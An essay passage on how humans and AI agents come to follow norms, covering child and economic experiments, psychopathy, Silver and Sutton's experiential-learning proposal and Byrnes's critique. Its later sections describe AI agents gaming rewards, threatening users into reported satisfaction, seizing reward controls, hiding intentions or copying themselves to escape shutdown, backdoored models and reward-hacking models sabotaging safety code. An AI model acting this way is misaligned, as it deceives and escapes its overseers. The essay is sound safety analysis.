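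A follow-up with another 24 three-year-olds tested whether children protest just because they dislike certain actions. All of them learned a version of daxing played with building blocks. Max then built with the blocks in the same way each time, but sometimes he had said he would dax and sometimes that he would rather build. The children protested mainly when he had said he would dax. Rakoczy (2008), in *Taking Fiction Seriously*, reports similar protests in games of pretence.

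Such experiments suggest that children pick up rules without first being sanctioned for breaking them. *Young children enforce social norms* attributes this to children's growing identification with their group, because selfish motives don't easily explain it. But children give up little by correcting a puppet. A child who insists that Max play properly may still take Max's biscuit when nobody is looking, and the experiments didn't test whether children would follow a rule when doing so was against their own interests.

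Researchers also disagree about what the protests mean. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms at all, so the studies provide only limited evidence about how children come to understand norms. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also examine how much the method can reveal. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers a simpler explanation in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023). People and other animals like what is familiar and find surprises unpleasant, she points out, so a child might react badly to odd behaviour without any notion of a rule. She cites an experiment in which children aged 4 to 13 learned that a group usually listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and gave explanations such as "that's not allowed".

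Familiarity alone doesn't explain the second puppet experiment very well, because Max's building was equally familiar in both conditions. The children must at least have connected his announcement with what he was supposed to do next. But a learner could make that connection without caring about the game or Max.

### Cooperation with and without punishment

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter measured how punishment affects cooperation. Students played in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group earned 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. If everyone gave everything, each player ended the round with 32 tokens. If one player gave nothing while the other three gave everything,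 that player ended with 44 and the others with 24.

The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which, after seeing what the others had given, they could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Some groups stayed together and others changed members every round. The average contributions, as a share of the 20 tokens, were:

| Groups | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
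| New members every round | 19% | 58% |
| Same members throughout | 38% | 85% |

Players punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further they fell below the group's standard, even though the punishers gained nothing material from it. The threat of punishment reduced free riding, even among strangers.

The effect of punishment also faded once punishment was no longer possible. In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published another experiment with 240 students, whose groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice. In half of the sessions, the students could punish each other for the first six rounds but not for the last six. Contributions fell when the option was removed and kept falling. Enforced cooperation had apparently produced compliance without much internalisation, though six rounds is much shorter than a childhood. The model of repeated choice predicts this result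 for an agent with a small *m*, the term for how much the agent minds breaking a norm, apart from any consequences.

Most of these students weren't simply selfish. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) explain that contributions usually decline because many people are willing to contribute if others do, but prefer to contribute slightly less than the others. Everyone then adjusts downwards. In earlier experiments that Fehr and Gächter (1998) reviewed, people returned favours even when they knew that the experimenter couldn't observe their individual choices. So punishment in these games both frightens selfish people and assures those who are willing to cooperate that they won't be the only ones.

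Later work makes the result look less universal. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game with students in 16 cities and reported in 2008 that in some, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished generous contributors. Punishment raised contributions much less there. Heyes adds that in more natural settings, people seldom pay to punish someone who has wronged a third party when nobody is watching. She suspects that players in the laboratory are partly trying to impress the experimenter. People might be just as reluctant to punish an AI that had wronged a stranger.

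### Lost wallets

A better way to look for internalised norms is to give people a temptation they can probably take without consequences. Alain Cohn and colleagues did this in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (*Science*, 2019). Their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and other public places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving a name or address. The wallets were transparent card cases that held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of about 13 dollars.

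About 40 per cent of employees wrote to the owner if the wallet had no money in it, and about 51 per cent did if it had some. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with about 94 dollars. The rate in those countries rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger one.

This result is difficult for any theory in which people are honest because they fear sanctions. In the model of repeated choice, more cash means a larger temptation *g*, so fewer people should have written if all else stayed the same. Employees may have thought the owner of a fuller wallet would try harder to find it, which would raise *p*, the chance of being caught. But Cohn and colleagues found that security cameras, the presence of witnesses and local laws on lost property couldn't account for the pattern. They think keeping a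 wallet feels more like theft when it holds more money. If so, *m* grows with the offence, sometimes faster than the temptation does.

Concern for the owner mattered too. When the researchers left out the key, which was useful only to the owner, the reporting rate fell by about nine percentage points.

Emails may be a poor measure of honesty where people prefer to keep a lost wallet safe until its owner calls. China had the lowest rates in the original study. When researchers repeated the experiment there, in a study published in 2023, they received similarly few emails, but they also checked how many wallets they could recover and found people considerably more honest than the emails suggested. Still, six employees in ten did nothing about an empty wallet, and most of them apparently cared less about the norm than about the trouble of writing an email.

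The experiment also can't show how these people became honest. Some may have had strict parents, some may have felt sorry for the owner, and nearly all were once dependent children. Looking at people who had a childhood but did not develop the concern helps separate these causes.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines shallow emotion, a lack of remorse and a readiness to manipulate people with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually measure it with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which has 20 items and a maximum score of 40. High scorers commit a lot of crime, which is unsurprising because several of the items are about past misconduct.

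Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend on the test. In 2021, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined 15 studies of about 11,500 adults and estimated its prevalence in the general population at 4.5 per cent, or 1.2 per cent when they counted only studies that used Hare's checklist. The rate is many times higher among prisoners.

Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser asked in 2010 whether psychopathic people fail to understand morality or just don't act on it. They gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record. In some dilemmas a person could save several lives only by physically harming someone, and in others the harm was less direct. All three groups judged the dilemmas in much the same way, rating the direct harms less permissible. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

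Fourteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and other studies have found some. In the 1990s James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders rated moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class, as equally serious, possibly because they wanted to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told 109 prisoners in advance how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs, so that a prisoner could not look good by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict who sorted the acts correctly, though scores on some parts of the checklist did. Julia Marshall and colleagues reviewed many such studies in 2018 and found that psychopathy is weakly linked to slightly unusual moral judgement. "Largely intact" is therefore a fair description of what psychopathic people know, and any deficit in that knowledge is much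 smaller than the gap between what they know and how they act.

Similarly, psychopathic offenders seem able to empathise but usually don't. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 of them while showing them films of hands caressing, hitting or pushing away other hands. Brain areas that normally respond as if the viewer were involved were less active in the offenders than in other men. Most of the difference went away when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt.

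All of these offenders had depended on adults as infants, and most had probably been punished more than the average person. So neither dependence nor social pressure reliably makes a person care about norms.

However, psychopathic people are an imperfect example of a learner without social drives. They tend to be impulsive and respond poorly to punishment, so in the model they have a low *d* as well as a low *m*. A patient agent with *m* = 0 would behave much better than they do as long as others could still cut it off.

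### Treating conduct and treating motives

If upbringing failed to instil concern, later social pressure might still do it. A maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, tried this from the late 1960s, with patients spending up to 80 hours a week in intense group therapy, much of which they ran themselves. Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier traced them about ten years later. Among patients who weren't psychopathic, 22 per cent had committed another violent offence, compared with 39 per cent of similar offenders who had gone to prison instead. The programme seemed to backfire among psychopathic patients, more than three-quarters of whom were violent again, compared with 55 per cent of untreated psychopathic offenders.

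Rice and her colleagues suggested that the therapy had taught all the patients to read other people's feelings, and that the psychopathic ones had used that skill to exploit people. The programme was bizarre even for its time, involving LSD and nude encounter sessions, and patients weren't randomly assigned to it. A 2004 review by Karen D'Silva and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to show that treatment makes psychopathic people worse.

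The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin had better results. It takes violent boys whom ordinary youth prisons can't manage, and its staff adjust each boy's privileges daily according to his recent behaviour. Michael Caldwell and colleagues followed 141 youths with strong psychopathic features for two years after their release. Those from ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely as those from Mendota to commit another violent offence. Again, the youths weren't randomly assigned, but the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

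Mendota's methods are close to what the argument from dependence requires, since the boys relied on the staff for everything they wanted and the consequences came quickly. Its results support step 5, the claim that a learner will comply when sanctions are prompt and consistent. The effects also lasted after the boys left, unlike those on Fehr and Gächter's students. But the study measured offences, and a boy who offends less may have come to care about other people or may only have learned that staying out of trouble benefits him.

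### What upbringing has to work with

Heyes makes the strongest case that experience and upbringing could be enough. She argues that humans inherit general learning abilities and a small "starter kit" of biases, such as attention to faces and voices, but no special machinery for norms. In her example, a Victorian child who has to stand up when an adult enters the room does so at first because adults smile at those who do. After many repetitions, standing up in that setting feels pleasant because smiles have so often followed it, and the child now does it for its own sake. She cites experiments in which agreeing with other people's opinions activated the brain's general reward system, and a study in which the same chemistry governed learning a group's preferences and learning which of two boxes earned points. She also notes that psychopathic people have trouble with learning in general, so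 their indifference to norms could come from a faulty learning process rather than a missing drive.

Upbringing makes a difference. In Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned young children from orphanages to foster families or to the usual institutional care. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that by early adolescence the fostered boys were less callous than the boys in the usual care, but they found no such difference among girls. Children in both groups had depended completely on adults, but the two groups had been treated very differently.

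Inheritance also matters. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins in a sample of about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-olds, and attributed roughly two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes. In a 2016 study by Luke Hyde and colleagues, adopted toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous. This tendency was much weaker if their adoptive mothers gave them a lot of praise and encouragement.

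But Heyes's own starter kit includes an unusual sensitivity to social rewards, which natural selection strengthened in humans. The Victorian child learns to enjoy standing up because smiles were already pleasant. This sensitivity is an innate social drive in the sense used here, even if it isn't specific to norms. Heyes disagrees with Chudek and Henrich about how much specialised equipment children need beyond it, but neither side describes a learner who is indifferent to other people's approval.

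A learner of that sort, as some critics think a reward-learning AI would be, could still come to value smiles if they reliably preceded electricity. Psychologists call this a conditioned reward, and it usually fades after the thing it predicted stops coming, as Pavlov's dogs gradually stopped salivating at a signal that no longer brought food. Most people, however, still like smiles even though nobody has fed them in return since they were small. An AI that had learned to like approval only because it came with electricity would probably stop liking it some time after it began generating its own.

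## Reward-learning agents and the dispute over Silver and Sutton's proposal

If designers made approval part of an AI's reward function from the start, the AI would not have to learn to like it. David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed something close to this in 2025. Both work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Silver helped create AlphaZero, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award in computer science. Steven Byrnes replied that an agent built to their plan would follow human norms only while doing so benefited it.

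### Rewards that users can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems trained on human writing are running out of good writing to learn from and can't discover much that people don't already know. They expect the next systems to learn mostly by acting and seeing what happens. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. They think future agents will keep learning for years, as people do, instead of starting afresh with every conversation.

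Companies that train chatbots often use people's ratings of the answers as the reward. Silver and Sutton object that the rater judges an answer before anyone has tried it. Someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it. Silver and Sutton call a reward *grounded* if it comes from what actually happened, such as an exam result, a resting heart rate or a user's report that the cake tasted good.

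An agent that pursued a single quantity of this kind would be hard to direct, so they suggest two levels of learning. At the lower level, the agent tries to earn a reward that the system calculates from many measurements. In its simplest form the calculation is a weighted sum,

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a measurement and each w is how much that measurement counts. At the upper level, users report how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the weights to increase their satisfaction. (Silver and Sutton would use a neural network, which can combine measurements in more complicated ways.) Suppose a woman asks for help getting fit, and the system gives steps a weight of 0.8 and sleep a weight of 0.2. The agent nags her into walking at five in the morning. She complains, both weights move to 0.5, and the agent lets her sleep.

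Silver and Sutton think their proposal could make agents safer, because an agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour. They mention the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet to do it. Under their proposal, signs of human concern would change the agent's reward before it got that far. They admit that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

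The plan relies on social pressure rather than on the agent's need for electricity or repairs. People's reactions shape what the agent finds rewarding. Complaining is also easier and quicker than cutting off the agent's supply, since a complaint takes almost no effort and reaches the agent within minutes. But the plan works only while users control the reward signal and the signal reflects what they really think.

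Silver now has a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that is trying to build an agent of this general kind. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. If the company achieves this ambition, its agent will have absorbed none of the norms that today's chatbots learn from their training text.

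### Sutton on agents with goals of their own

Sutton doubts that an AI's goals need to match people's goals. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* (2023), Sutton told a conference in Toronto that people have different goals and still find ways to live together, so AI agents with their own goals could work peacefully with people too. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. But he suggested that some AIs might one day be more like citizens than tools, and said it would be unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves.

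Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of Richards's co-authors, was on the same panel. According to Rifat, Agüera y Arcas said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The dodo and the great auk, which humans drove to extinction, count against this claim.

Sutton said more about the balance of power in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He thinks that AIs or technologically enhanced people will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, for four reasons:

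1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton encourages people to feel good about this. When Patel suggested giving AIs prosocial values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. He accepted that parents teach their children general principles, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

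Sutton does not argue in either the Toronto session or the interview that AIs will follow norms because they need people for power and repair. His fourth reason even counts against relying on that need, since agents that gain resources and power also gain better alternatives to cooperating with people. His hope for cooperation therefore has to apply to agents that could manage without people. Ordinary human coexistence is only partial evidence for that hope, because neighbours who want different things usually have roughly equal strength, the same police force and similar social drives.

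The wish for voluntary change has the same difficulty. If AIs came to hold most of the power, change would stay voluntary only if they cared whether people had agreed to it. Sutton told Patel that a reward function is arbitrary, giving the examples of winning for a chess program and perhaps getting nuts for a squirrel. On that account, an AI would find people's consent rewarding only if a designer included it in the reward function.

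Sutton's idea of an "age of design" makes this more pressing. The phrase comes from the title of his talk *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, which the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) published in 2025. In the interview, he contrasts children, whom people can produce without understanding how their intelligence works, with AIs, which people design and can change. The contrast is fair, but children are born with social drives that their parents didn't have to understand, whereas an AI's designers would have to know what to write to give it such drives.

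### The man in the queue

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that an agent built to their plan would be indifferent to whether its users lived or died.

He asks the reader to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. An observer can learn from this that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who stand there get some after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. None of this gives the observer a reason to queue. An observer who already likes ice cream will queue to get some, but one who finds a way to walk to the front without trouble will do that instead. Knowing how the other customers feel does not change this, since hunters also think carefully about what a deer wants and still hunt it.

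Byrnes says that most people, by contrast, pick up some "ought" along with the facts, and more of it if they like or admire Ahmed. Likewise, people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. He attributes this to innate social drives, which he thinks more than 95 per cent of people have. An agent without them would be much like a psychopathic person.

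According to Byrnes, because people are used to other people, they mistakenly assume that an agent which finds it worthwhile to cooperate in 95 per cent of situations will also cooperate in the other 5 per cent. A person with a habit of honesty often does, but an agent that weighs the temptation *g* against the threat each time has no reason to. The 5 per cent could also matter most, since they include the situations in which the agent stands to gain unusually much.

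Byrnes thinks the fact that chatbots are mostly polite is evidence about chatbots but not about agents that learn from experience, so he doesn't treat them as a counterexample. Chatbots learned from text written by mostly decent people. When a chatbot learns to predict that the next letter is "a", it also learns to write "a" in the same place, so it reproduces the writers' behaviour without needing any wish to be like them. An agent that learns from experience can't copy people so directly. Hearing someone apologise is different from making the movements that produce an apology, and the agent will connect the two only if it has some reason to.

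Sutton's view of learning strengthens Byrnes's case. He told Patel that animals have no basic learning process called imitation, and that "squirrels don't go to school." Patel answered with Joseph Henrich's point that people have to copy skills too complicated for anyone to work out alone, such as hunting seals in the Arctic. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. Yet Chudek and Henrich trace human norms to this kind of copying, together with enforcement. An agent that learned as squirrels do might become extremely capable without acquiring any norms.

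### Earning approval by other means

The user feedback in Silver and Sutton's plan is supposed to supply what the squirrel lacks. Byrnes answers that an agent could earn its reward without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call *specification gaming*. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

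These tricks would annoy the user, and the upper level of the plan is meant to correct them. But an agent rewarded for the user's satisfaction could also threaten the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes quotes a podcast in which Silver says that an AI whose overall goal was human well-being would respond to distress signals and stop making paperclips. Silver also said that he did not claim to have the answers and the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes thinks that an agent that earned more reward when people showed fewer signs of distress would have a motive to change the people.

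He concludes that adjusting the weights can't help if every available set leads to dangerous behaviour. He supports this with examples but doesn't prove that a safe set is impossible. But he also invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function so that others can look for loopholes, which seems a fair request to make of people proposing one.

Byrnes concedes that the plan would work for quite a while. Programmers already train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change something and try again. They would do the same with a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving its boat in circles. The method stops working once an agent can plan well enough to avoid being switched off. Just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch, an agent that expects to be switched off would hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere.

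A commenter thought specification gaming might hold back progress, and companies would have to solve it before their systems became dangerous. Byrnes replied that companies could instead give people a reward button and tell them to press it only once they were sure the work was good. For example, they could ask the AI to earn a billion dollars and press the button only after the money arrived. He compared this to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and then saying that only you know how to make more.

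This is the argument from dependence with reward in place of electricity, and Byrnes partly accepts it. He expects the agent to work hard for whoever controls the button until it can seize the button itself. He thinks keeping the button in a guarded underground bunker would only delay the seizure. In the model of repeated choice, taking the button is the agent's outside option, and everything people do to protect the button keeps *F* low.

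The button also rewards the AI for convincing people, even though the most convincing answer isn't always the one they need. Byrnes would not trust an AI trained this way to work out how to make AI safe. Experts in that field have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound, so the AI could earn its reward with a persuasive wrong answer.

### How long a habit lasts without its sanction

An agent that had obeyed norms for years might go on obeying them, depending on how it learns. Suppose breaking a norm gives the agent a reward of −4 when people punish it, and people have always punished it, so the agent's estimate *v* of the value of breaking the norm is −4. Its estimate for complying is 1. Then people lose the power to punish, and breaking the norm now gives a reward of 6.

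A simple learning agent moves its estimate part of the way towards each new result. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule is

v ← v + 0.1(6 − v).

After one unpunished breach, v is −3. Over the next six, it rises to −2.1, −1.29, −0.56, 0.10, 0.69 and 1.22, so breaking the norm looks better than complying only after the seventh breach. After n breaches, v = 6 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ, because the gap between the estimate and the true value starts at 10 and shrinks by a tenth each time.

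| Learning rate | Value of a breach when the punishment stops | Unpunished breaches before breaking looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −4 | 7 |
| 0.01 | −4 | 69 |
| 0.1 | −94 | 29 |

In the last row, the estimate starts ten times as far from the truth, but the habit survives only about four times as many breaches, which is a reason not to rely on severity.

But an agent that values a breach at −4 will not choose one. It can discover that the punishment has stopped only by breaking the norm, either by accident or because it sometimes tries actions at random. If it tries a breach at one opportunity in a hundred, seven breaches take about 700 opportunities. If it never breaks the norm, v stays at −4.

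Animals can get stuck like this. In 1953 the psychologist Richard Solomon and his colleagues reported on dogs that had learned to jump a barrier at a signal to escape a severe electric shock. After the experimenters turned the shock off, the dogs kept jumping, some for hundreds of trials, so they never found out that it was safe to stay.

Silver and Sutton's agents would be harder to fool, since they would plan with a *world model*, a learned prediction of what each action will lead to. Suppose such an agent knows that a breach earns a reward of 6 if nobody punishes it and −4 if somebody does. If q is the chance of punishment, the expected reward is 6(1 − q) − 4q = 6 − 10q, which is more than the reward of 1 for complying whenever q is below one half. The agent could work this out without committing seven breaches. It could comply when it put q at 0.6, then break the norm the next day after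 learning that the inspector had retired.

Byrnes expects powerful agents to behave more like this planner than like the dogs. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he says that such agents turn a lesson like "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He points to the experience of researchers in the 2010s, who found that such programs exploited any loophole in their objective unless somebody made a special effort to prevent it.

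### When an aversion survives planning

Yet Byrnes's own account gives optimists their best example. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though they know it would feel wonderful, which means their world model predicts a large reward. Byrnes explains that the brain uses its value function to judge a plan in advance, and the reward function corrects that judgement only after the act. If the value function rates taking the drug as bad, the person never takes it, so the rating is never corrected. Some people go further and change their own rewards, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

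So the planner in the worked example would switch if experience had taught it to dislike punishment, but it might not if experience had taught it to dislike stealing. In that case, it could foresee getting away with a theft and still rate the whole plan at −4. A lasting aversion to stealing would play the role of *m* in the model, which is the agent's loss from breaking a norm in itself. An agent that valued its own honesty might also protect that honesty, as the alcoholic protects his sobriety.

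An agent that learned to dislike stealing while it depended on humans might not keep that dislike afterwards. A person who refuses heroin usually has a job, a family and a body to lose, so other rewards keep supporting the aversion. Once the agent no longer depends on humans, nothing else in a typical reward function would support its dislike of stealing. The mechanism would also protect a dislike of interference by programmers just as well as it protects good values, which is why Byrnes presents the drug example as a problem for whoever writes the reward function. One lapse can also undo the aversion, since a person who tries the drug learns how it feels.

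Dangerous breaches also differ from thefts that an agent could repeat until its estimate changed. An agent that copies itself out of its owners' control needs to do so only once, and any reward or punishment would come too late to teach it anything. The agent's judgment of the plan beforehand is therefore what would matter.

### Whether pretending would pay

In several objections to Byrnes's February 2026 post, readers suggested that real concern for others might be the better strategy even for a selfish agent. One wrote that pretending to care about friends while exploiting them whenever possible would be disastrous in the long run, because people are good at reading one another and keeping up the pretense takes effort. The commenter thought an AI would be easier for overseers to read than a person, because they could see everything it did, look inside it and test it in invented situations.

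Byrnes answered that it is easy to keep two stories apart, as people do when they discuss a television programme's plot and then its actors. He suspects that lying exhausts people emotionally because they care about those they deceive, and that an agent without social drives would not have this problem. He adds that today's language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. If researchers could detect scheming inside an AI, he expects that they would find some, and that training the AI until the detector no longer found any could teach it to hide its thoughts.

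The commenter is right that good detection makes deceit unlikely to benefit an agent that depends on humans, and reasonably adds that the detectors could improve along with the agents. But a man who loses his friends by cheating them suffers because he needs or wants friends. The objection gives an agent little reason to be sincere once it neither needs nor wants friends.

Another reader argued that if most humans were ruthless, human laws and norms must restrain them remarkably well and might do the same for AIs. A different reader replied that laws barely restrain human sociopaths, even though sociopaths are bad at getting around them, and wouldn't restrain an AI that was good at it. Both could be right if laws restrained AIs only until the AIs became clever or strong enough to evade them.

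### Building the drive in

Byrnes is still looking for a solution, but he guesses that some reward function and upbringing would produce an AI that is both intelligent and kind, since humans are intelligent and many are kind.

Byrnes thinks human social rewards differ in kind from the feedback in Silver and Sutton's plan. Their system would respond to outward signs, such as a smile or a satisfaction score, which an agent can fake or extort. He argues that in people, the reward also depends on what the person receiving it is thinking. Many people get no pleasure from admiration they know they obtained under false pretences. A drive like this would close many loopholes, but he says nobody knows how the brain produces it.

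A commenter raised the case of a captured revolutionary who dies under torture without revealing a secret. Byrnes explains this without any special mechanism, saying that in some people the drive to feel liked and admired is stronger than the drive to avoid pain. If he is right, social rewards can outweigh severe pain and the loss of everything the person could have enjoyed afterwards. This is encouraging for the argument from dependence, because the people whose admiration matters may be unable to help or punish the prisoner.

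Other details of the drive are less reassuring. When the same commenter asked why people don't just form groups and admire one another all day, Byrnes said that admiration pleases most when it comes from someone who feels important, meaning that a lot is at stake in dealing with them. If a friend adored him whatever he did, he said, he might start taking her for granted and try to impress somebody else. An AI with a faithful copy of this drive might likewise lose interest in human approval once people could no longer help or harm it. Designers would have to copy the part of the drive that makes a person keep a promise to the dying without copying the part that makes them lose interest in people whose approval is assured.

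One reader of the 2026 post saw no need to understand any of this. The reader argued that evolution selected people for seeming like good allies, so similar selection on AIs would probably work too, whatever circuits it produced. Byrnes replied that evolution selected the human reward function itself, whereas programmers normally write an AI's reward function and let the agent learn under it. Developers could in principle search over reward functions instead. But they would then be choosing agents that looked trustworthy while people could still test them, so the search might favour agents that were good at pretending to be trustworthy.

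### Whether trained character survives further learning

A company could also start with a polite language model and then let it learn from experience. Byrnes doubts that the politeness would last. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would invent new sciences. To do that, they would have to keep changing themselves and would need some way to tell good ideas from bad. He thinks only success at some objective could provide it, and that over the centuries the objective's influence on the AIs would replace that of the original human text.

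A commenter on the 2026 post disagreed and put the chance that a good character would survive at more than 50 per cent. The commenter argued that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which tends to reinforce those values. Developers could also continue character training, which teaches a model to be honest and considerate, for as long as the model keeps learning.

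The update rule from the worked example can describe this too. Let s be the share of an agent's dispositions that comes from character training, and let c be the share of character training in what it learns next. If each round of learning replaces a tenth of the old influences,

s ← s + 0.1(c − s).

An agent that starts at s = 1 and gets no further character training (c = 0) falls below 0.1 after 22 rounds. If a fifth of each round is character training (c = 0.2), s approaches 0.2 and never falls below it. These numbers are invented, and 0.2 may or may not be enough to make an agent keep its promises. Preserving norms this way also requires someone to keep providing the training. If people provide it, the agent's good character still depends on them after its power supply no longer does, and if the agent could refuse the training, this would work only if it wanted to be trained.

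### Evidence on persistence

In experiments, artificial agents sometimes keep a learned habit after the reward for it ends and sometimes lose it. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported on an agent that had learned, purely by trial and error, to reach a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The habit had outlasted its reward, but the researchers had also stopped training the agent, so it could not learn to change.

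Later training doesn't always remove a habit either. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The models kept the habit through later safety training. That training rarely included the situation that triggered the bad behaviour, much as the dogs never tested the floor. A good habit might survive for the same reason.

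A third experiment gave contrary evidence. In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic let a language model learn to cheat on programming tasks by fooling the tests. As rewards taught it to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, despite what it had absorbed from human text. It tried to sabotage code for safety research in about 12 per cent of trials. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations but not in all of its work as an agent.

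These results suggest that habits last when learning stops or doesn't affect them, and weaken when an agent keeps learning in a world that rewards other behavior. Silver and Sutton want agents that never stop learning. Such agents would keep good habits only if the world kept rewarding them, or if the agents never tried anything else.

Two of the three experiments used language models, however, and the third used a simple game, so none of them tests a capable agent that learned its norms from experience alone. Byrnes has said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained an AI by reinforcement learning from a random start, with no human text, and it did not turn out psychopathic. If Ineffable Intelligence builds the agent that its investors describe, the company will come close to running that test.

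## Simulated societies in which agents punish norm-breakers

Researchers have already run small-scale versions of such a test. They put simple agents into a computer game where the agents learn entirely by trial and error and can punish one another. These agents are far too limited to scheme as Byrnes fears a superintelligence would. But the experimenters can decide exactly who may punish whom, for what, and what the punisher loses by doing so, which nobody can do with a real society.

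Much of this work comes from Google DeepMind. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) set out the theory behind it in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. In their theory, appropriate conduct among strangers is whatever the community's approval and disapproval support. A sanction is any remark or action that conveys approval or disapproval, including praise. A norm exists when people across a large group customarily approve of some behaviour or disapprove of its opposite. Queueing is a norm in Britain because strangers glare at anyone who pushes in. A norm doesn't have to be good, and every member of the group could follow it purely to avoid disapproval, without believing in it.

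Leibo and colleagues also separate explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which people recognise but can't put into a single rule. This distinction helps the argument from dependence, because an agent might learn an implicit norm from how people react even though no programmer can write it into a reward function.

### Learning to punish before learning to comply

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested whether agents could learn from punishment something they couldn't find out alone. Eight agents at a time moved around a two-dimensional world full of coloured berries. Each berry was worth 4 points, but pink berries were poisonous. Starting 100 time steps after an agent ate a pink berry, it got only 1 point for each berry it ate. Each agent was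 a separate neural network that started with random settings and saw only the coloured squares around it. Agents could also fire a beam at each other, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

The researchers compared three versions of this world:

- With no rules, agents had to discover the poison for themselves.
- With one taboo, an agent that ate a pink berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20.
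- With two taboos, eating a certain harmless berry also set off the change of colour.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too late for them to connect it with the berry. With a taboo, they did learn, because prompt punishment solved the problem of delayed consequences that Richards described. Groups with taboos eventually earned more than groups without them, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

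In the middle stages of training, the groups with two taboos earned the most, even though avoiding the harmless berry had no benefit in itself. Köster and colleagues explain that the extra taboo gave agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender is the same skill whatever the offence, whereas an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. In both versions with taboos, agents became better at punishing before rule-breaking fell. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

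People may need practice at punishing AI systems too. A company that has never restricted an AI over a small offence might be slow and clumsy when it has to restrict one over a serious offence. An agent that behaved perfectly until it was ready to break away would give its overseers no practice.

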